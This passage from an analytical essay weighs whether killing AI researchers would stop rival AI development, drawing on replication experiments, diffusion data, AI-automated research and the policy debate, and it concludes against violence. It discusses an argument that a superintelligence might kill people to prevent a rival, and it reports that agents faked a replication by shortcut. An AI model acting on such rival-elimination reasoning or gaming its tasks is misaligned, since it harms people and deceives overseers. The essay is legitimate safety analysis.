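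The new system had an average gap of 10 per cent. The best rival, which also drew on the code of cited papers, averaged 35 per cent, and a simple general-purpose agent averaged 80 per cent. Li and colleagues then removed one stage at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Version of the system | Gap, recommendation (%) | Gap, time series (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Without analysing the code of cited papers | 21.8 | 25.4 |
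| Without lessons from many projects | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Without selecting the most relevant cited papers | 44.3 | 47.7 |
| Without running the code and correcting it | 49.6 | 52.3 |

Trial and error mattered most, followed by choosing what to read. Choosing what to read takes a modest version of the judgement that Collins and Thorne attribute to small groups of experts. Here a language model chose well enough to be useful, though only for established papers with public code.

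Code published by other teams also filled many of the gaps, supplying more than 70 per cent of the system's first draft in the recommendation and time-series tasks. Killing a research group would not remove that code, so the fourth premise of the erasure argument, that nobody else can supply what is missing, looks weak for research of this kind.

The experiment does not fully support the labels. Collins's somatic knowledge depends on a human body and brain, whereas the authors could often have explained in a sentence an error that appears when a program runs. Li and colleagues also define tacit knowledge as details that the paper omits and that their full set of resources can recover, so by that definition none of it can be lost for good. Anything unrecoverable would show up only in the remaining gap, which was 25 per cent for detecting anomalies in time series and 3 per cent for long-term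 forecasting.

The system could also compare its results with the published ones and keep correcting its work. Survivors rebuilding a known model would have a similar advantage, but a team trying to surpass that model would not know what score to expect.

### An hour on part of a chip

Falck and colleagues tested a wider range of research on much less hardware. They took 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026, removed one graph of results at a time, and asked an agent to redo the experiment and draw the missing graph. This gave 310 tasks. They used 242 to train Faraday and the other 68, which covered the use of AI in other sciences, to test it. The agent had internet access, 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200 chip. If the original experiment was too big, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version.

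Every agent did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest two reasons: the models had seen less discussion of recent work during training, and recent experiments tend to use more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down. The first reason agrees with Collins and Thorne, who expect models to be weakest where people have written least. The second has nothing to do with tacit knowledge, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

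Some agents reproduced the appearance of a result without the process behind it. One paper describes Voyager, an agent that learns skills in the game Minecraft and later uses them on new tasks. Claude's best attempt supplied a library that already included the skills needed for those tasks, so it never tested whether learned skills carry over. Faraday ran a learning phase first. Survivors who relied on agents to rebuild lost work would need to check for such shortcuts, which takes some of the expertise they might lack.

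Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 per cent of the machine-learning tasks and 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. An AI judge gave these scores, and they are rough. Falck and colleagues compared the judge's rankings with those of human experts on tasks selected because two versions of the judge disagreed about them. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19. Two experts agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.30, so even specialists often differ about what counts as a good replication.

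A failed attempt does not show that only the authors had the missing knowledge. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday failed on several papers whose results they have good reason to trust. A better agent, or the same one with more time, might have succeeded with those papers.

### Learning from records of experts at work

Papers contain what their authors chose to write. Organisations also keep records of experts at work, such as messages, code reviews and comments on experiments. These may reveal habits that the experts could not have described. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on mathematics tutoring.

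They used an existing collection of 700 online tutoring conversations with children in the first five years of school. Each one ended with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and expert teachers had added the replies they would have given. They gave GPT-4o examples of these conversations, and it wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and drawn up three steps from their answers.

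The researchers then asked people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to each reply to five mistakes. Some received one of three sets of steps written by GPT-4o, some received the experts' own steps, and some received no guidance. After exclusions, 456 people remained in the five groups. Those who received GPT-4o's steps based on real conversations came closer to the experts' standard than those who received the experts' own steps.

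This is good evidence that experts' behaviour can reveal more than their explanations, as Polanyi would have expected. If a research group had kept detailed records, a model might recover some of a dead colleague's unspoken habits from them. But the differences between experts and novices were easy to find in this study because both groups had answered the same questions, and few workplaces have records that allow such a direct comparison. The analysis also suggests that GPT-4o mainly picked up how experts communicate with pupils, and a short reply to a child is much simpler than a decision about a training run.

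### How far this is from a frontier training run

The replication experiments used far less computing than training a leading model does. In a larger test, Falck and colleagues had Faraday and Claude try to redo an experiment from each of eight papers at full scale. Each attempt could use eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for up to eight hours, or 64 chip-hours. Faraday scored higher on five of the eight. A hypothetical but plausible training run on 50,000 chips for 60 days would use 72 million chip-hours, more than a million times as many.

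The difference in scale changes which knowledge is valuable. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the most useful step was to run the program, see what went wrong and try again. An agent can do that many times a day with a small program, but a developer cannot keep repeating a 60-day run until it works, so it relies more on people who remember earlier failures, or on good records of them. Some problems may also appear only at full size, when thousands of chips must work together for weeks.

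In another respect, the task in these experiments is harder than the one survivors would face. The agents had to work from a published paper without the original team's code. A developer that had lost senior researchers would still have its training code, data, saved weights and the junior engineers who had worked on the last run. An outside rival trying to match it would have none of these, and leading developers publish far less about their largest models than academic authors do about their small ones.

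## Whether killing AI researchers would stop rival AI developers

The idea that killing AI researchers might prevent a rival AI comes mainly from an argument about what a superintelligence would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, they argue that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI's aims match people's interests, so a superintelligence built by anyone with methods like today's would kill everyone. They reason partly that developers grow their models through training instead of designing them, and do not understand how the resulting models work, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

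### The argument about a rival

People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks this would give the first a reason to remove them if it didn't care about them. The second might have different aims, and could compete with the first for energy and materials or try to shut it down.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares also rejects two reasons for hoping that an indifferent AI would leave people alone. The first is that it might gain by trading with them. Soares thinks a capable enough AI could gain more by taking people apart and using their atoms to make a better trading partner. The second is that horses are still around although people no longer need them for work. Soares says they survive only because some people like horses, and nobody knows how to make an AI like people in that way. Critics reply that an AI with even a slight concern for people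 might spare them, because it would give up very little by doing so.

An AI able to kill everyone to prevent a rival superintelligence could presumably instead seize the data centres and advanced chips needed to train one. Soares expects killing everybody to be easier than watching them, but the AI would need to watch only a few sites if those were the only places in the world that could train a rival. If the AI still depended on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, killing them all would soon stop it too. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that already has machines able to run an economy without people. A less powerful AI, or a human attacker, could at most kill some of the people who know how to train models, and the five premises of the erasure argument apply to that case.

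### What laboratories know and have not published

Leading AI developers clearly know valuable things that outsiders do not. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

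Anthropic's redactions support the first premise less than they might seem to. The company could redact only words, figures or charts, so what it removed was secret but not tacit, and its remaining staff could still read it if the people who produced it died.

Anthropic also has extensive records of its daily work. To measure how much of its research AI performs, it drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Collins and Thorne argued that the newest judgements in a field pass through conversation, and this is probably true in AI laboratories too. But if much of that conversation happens on Slack, the company has a copy. People reading the messages may learn that an experienced researcher distrusted a promising result, and when, but the messages will not tell them why.

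Some know-how almost certainly exists only in people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides making a leading model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which involves deciding what to try. Engineering leaves code behind, so the claim that know-how exists only in people is most plausible for research.

The second premise is that there are few of these people. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 with a core team of about 25. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credits well over 200 contributors, and Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models lists more than 900 authors. Most of them were not essential, and perhaps only a few dozen people at each company could plan a very large training run, though no public count exists. But several companies in the United States and China each have such a group, so the worldwide total is not small even if each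 group is.

The know-how also spreads when staff change jobs, because those who leave take their knowledge with them and those who stay keep theirs. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic.

Such departures are a mild test of how losing important people affects a laboratory. OpenAI later released GPT-4 in March 2023, ahead of every competitor. In the same year, researchers who had worked on Meta's Llama models left to help found the French company Mistral. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, describes how Meta's laboratory recovered from this "exodus" and released Llama 2 70B, the first open model to approach the frontier. Neither laboratory lost close to all its experts, and people who resign can hand over their work first. The cases show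 only that a well-funded laboratory can keep going after losing several leading researchers at once.

### How fast others have caught up

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release its weights. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how other developers caught up. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, which came out 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself.

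Cottier estimates that the copying project, OPT-175B, took only 78 days of those 23 months. It had a core team of 11 and used about $6 million of computing power, including trial runs, compared with about $49 million for the original. Better chips explain part of the saving, and engineers could also use newly published methods and free software.

Cottier thinks the main obstacle for most developers was the cost of computing power, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but had lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful. Once OpenAI had shown the result, others knew it was worth paying for. Hiroshima had a similar effect on the Soviet bomb programme. Killing OpenAI's staff after the paper came out would not have erased what other developers had learned from it. Cottier estimates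 that even if OpenAI had never published, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

Cottier also estimated roughly how far money could make up for a lack of experience. A group with only about $2 million for computing would have needed the talent and hardware of the world's top three to seven laboratories, because its budget left little room for mistakes. With about $10 million, it could have managed with around four people who had two years' experience between them of training fairly large models. On these figures, losing the best experts would have made copying GPT-3 about five times as expensive, but still possible. However, EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had set out to copy GPT-3 and had not managed it by the time Cottier wrote.

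A harder test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1-preview. OpenAI had released o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, four months earlier. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1's weights and an account of how it had trained the model. As far as is known, nobody from OpenAI had helped. But OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, so the achievement may have been less independent than it looked.

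More recent releases show how common such catching up has become. In Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the lag is the number of days between the release of a model's weights and the earlier date on which a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
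| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Open-weight models fall further behind proprietary ones until someone releases a better open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

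Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so the larger figure may be closer to the real lag.

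All these figures could mislead anyone predicting what would happen if the leading laboratories lost their staff. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. Followers also learn from the leaders which approaches work, and some train their models on the leaders' output. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. If every leader vanished, the followers would probably reach today's best level within a year, but nobody knows how fast they would improve after that.

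Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Moonshot's methods could therefore be lost with its staff and files. But DeepSeek, Amazon and others have their own recipes, and an attacker would have to destroy all of them.

### Replacements, human and artificial

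Replacements could come from a large pool. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. Few of these researchers have run a training job on tens of thousands of chips, but many understand the methods well enough to learn how. Engineers who run weather models or large internet services know other parts of the work, such as keeping thousands of computers busy on one problem.

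AI research also has a source of replacements that no weapons programme or shipyard had, because AI models do some of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index to measure their share. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to IT之家, Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but people were involved in all the work that Anthropic measured.

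The 26 per cent figure therefore does not mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research would continue if its researchers died. Somebody still chooses the task, gives the instruction and decides whether to believe the result. Claude models also made the ratings, which may be too generous to Claude or too harsh. One instance studied how each task was done, and a separate one graded it.

METR also found, without relying on those ratings, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and it thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the increase after adjusting for the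 extra computing power Anthropic gave its researchers.

Google DeepMind's experience seemed different. As of October 2026, the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. By late November, its chief was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The chief's claim came from an interview about new products, which is weaker evidence than the October measurement, but the two statements could both be true if the speed-up was recent or had not yet appeared in the company's index.

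Whether AI can replace experts depends mostly on which tasks it can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

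AI is therefore best at replacing engineers, whose knowledge already survives largely in code, and worst at replacing the people who decide what to try. This slightly strengthens the argument that killing researchers could erase the capability. But AI may also become better at deciding what to try, since models could do an hour's work in March 2025 and can now do more than a day's. Experts at a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research was. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

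A formula that Tadepalli takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows what a loss of labour might do to the pace of research:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human and artificial, and C is the computing power for experiments. If C stays the same and half the labour disappears, progress slows to 0.5^0.55, or about 68 per cent, of its former speed. With a tenth of the labour left it falls to 28 per cent, and with a hundredth to 8 per cent. Progress falls by less than labour does because each remaining researcher has more computing power to use.

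The formula treats all labour as equal, so it does not account for losing someone whose judgement nobody else shares. It also describes small changes better than catastrophes. Still, it suggests why even a very large loss might slow AI research instead of stopping it, and why AI labour matters so much. If AI working alone could supply a tenth of the present labour, research would continue at more than a quarter of its present speed with no human researchers. Anthropic's measurements contain no evidence that AI could do this in August 2026.

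### How governments might react

No government has yet responded to a mass killing of AI researchers, so any prediction about the fifth premise rests on analogy. Governments already treat advanced AI as a matter of national power, which is why the United States restricts the sale of AI chips to China. A country that lost researchers to a foreign attack would probably put the survivors under guard, move the work to secret sites and pay for more of it. Iran's response to the loss of its nuclear scientists supports this prediction. Countries that had not been attacked would see a chance to get ahead and a new reason to protect their own programmes.

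Some researchers would leave the field out of fear. They could leave more easily than Iran's scientists, because a good programmer can find well-paid work elsewhere.

An attack could also damage attempts to slow AI development by agreement. Anthropic says its figures would probably change if developers coordinated to slow down, as its chief executive has proposed. Such an agreement requires some trust between rivals, and a government would be unlikely to trust a rival it suspected of killing its scientists.

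People might react very differently if they learned that an AI had carried out the attack. Survivors would have a powerful reason to switch off data centres and much less reason to train a similar model. Some governments might instead rush to build an AI to defend themselves. Killing only the researchers could therefore make a rival more likely, or lead to the attacking AI's own shutdown. This is a practical reason to think that the argument about preventing a rival leads either to killing nearly everyone or to killing nobody.

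### Expensive runs and scarce chips

A defender of the erasure argument could accept most of this and reply that frontier AI is too expensive to relearn by trial and error. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the hypothetical run of 72 million chip-hours in the previous section would cost $180 million and take 60 days. An inexperienced team that failed three times before it succeeded would spend $720 million and eight months. Investors might give up after the second failure. Existing models would still earn money, so their owners might decide to rely on that income instead of training better ones. The skill of training them would then fade through disuse, as the skill of nuclear testing did in Nevada.

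Killing AI researchers could stop rival developers, but only if nobody wanted a better model enough to pay for a new team's failed training runs. Several companies and governments could afford them. A new team would also limit the cost by trying its methods on small models first, and it could stop a large run as soon as it started to go wrong.

Part of the skill of keeping a large training run going is also already built into software. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. A new team that inherited those systems would not have to write them again.

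Chipmaking offers a better argument that killing experts could erase a capability. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which rely on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The work depends heavily on what Collins called unrecognized knowledge. Intel long had a policy, "Copy Exactly!", of reproducing an existing factory down to small details when it built a new one, because engineers could not be sure which details affected the chips. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, had the documents, machines and money for its first advanced plant in Arizona, but still needed people who had done the work before. It postponed production by about a year, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in experienced staff from Taiwan.

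If those skills disappeared, restoring them from drawings and surviving machines might take many years. China's attempt to make its own advanced lithography machines shows some of the difficulty. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype, but it had not yet produced working chips.

However, an attack on AI researchers would leave the chip factories and their staff untouched, so the tacit skill in chip-making would survive and help AI development continue. Even if the factories stopped, existing chips would last for some time. More than half of the interruptions in Meta's run involved the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 10 per cent of its chips a year and half of them in six or seven years. Many of the faults were probably repairable, although older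 chips may fail more often.

### Three sizes of loss

How much would be lost depends on how many people died and what else was destroyed.

If a single leading laboratory lost its entire research staff, its models would keep running for as long as technicians maintained the computers. With the laboratory's code and logs, and Claude or a similar model to help read them, new staff might need a year or more to train a better model. Meanwhile, competitors would continue their own work, and users who wanted a better model would buy one from them. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best proprietary one, and other leading laboratories are presumably closer than that, so the world as a whole would lose a few months at most.

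The loss of the whole profession would be far more serious. If everyone in the world who had ever trained a large model died, but universities, power stations and chip factories carried on, AI development would depend on recruits from outside. Like the Soviet bomb designers, they would have detailed documents and no experienced colleague, but they would also have working models, the original code and AI tools that could run and correct much of it. Cottier estimates that four people with six months' experience each could have copied GPT-3 on a generous budget, which suggests that recruits could regain that level within a year or two. Matching today's best models would take longer, and the first new models might well be worse than the old ones.

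This case is also artificial. There are many thousands of AI researchers, living and working among other people in dozens of countries. A disaster that killed them all would also kill a great many others and probably damage much of what the recruits would need.

In a society too damaged to run data centres, AI development would stop, and so would most use of existing models. Copies of the weights might survive on disks, and people could run small models on whatever computers still had power. If chip factories stayed closed for decades, chip-making skills would fade, and a later generation might have to reinvent much of the process. This would come close to uninvention because it would meet MacKenzie and Spinardi's conditions: a long halt, no successors and nobody doing the work elsewhere. The cause would be the collapse of industry rather than the deaths of AI researchers, since any who survived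 could do almost no AI development without data centres.

A superintelligence that needed data centres would also have to keep human industry from collapsing until it had replaced that industry with its own. If human industry collapsed after that, human researchers would have no chips or electricity and would be a small threat to it.

### Why people who want to halt AI reject violence

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop superintelligence development worldwide, and both have spoken against violence towards the people who work on it. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a data centre that violated the ban, by air strike if necessary. Some readers took this as encouragement to attack AI companies. He replied that he meant governments openly enforcing a treaty, and that he opposed attacks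 by individuals. PauseAI, a campaign group that began in 2023, also commits its members to non-violence.

Their moral objection is that killing people for their research is murder, even if the killer believes the research endangers the world. People who are certain they are preventing a catastrophe have often been wrong. Many of the researchers also worry about AI's dangers and work on making it safer, sometimes in the same teams that train the models.

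Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would be fatal no matter who built it. If so, killing some researchers would achieve little while others continued the work. Developers have repeatedly matched the leaders within months, which supports this practical objection. Violence would also discredit the campaign for a treaty and make governments less willing to listen.

A treaty would limit computing power, which is easier to control than knowledge. Rethink Priorities judged computing power the most promising input for governments to regulate, ahead of data and ideas. Governments can count chips and inspect data centres. Researchers who obey the treaty can move on to other work.
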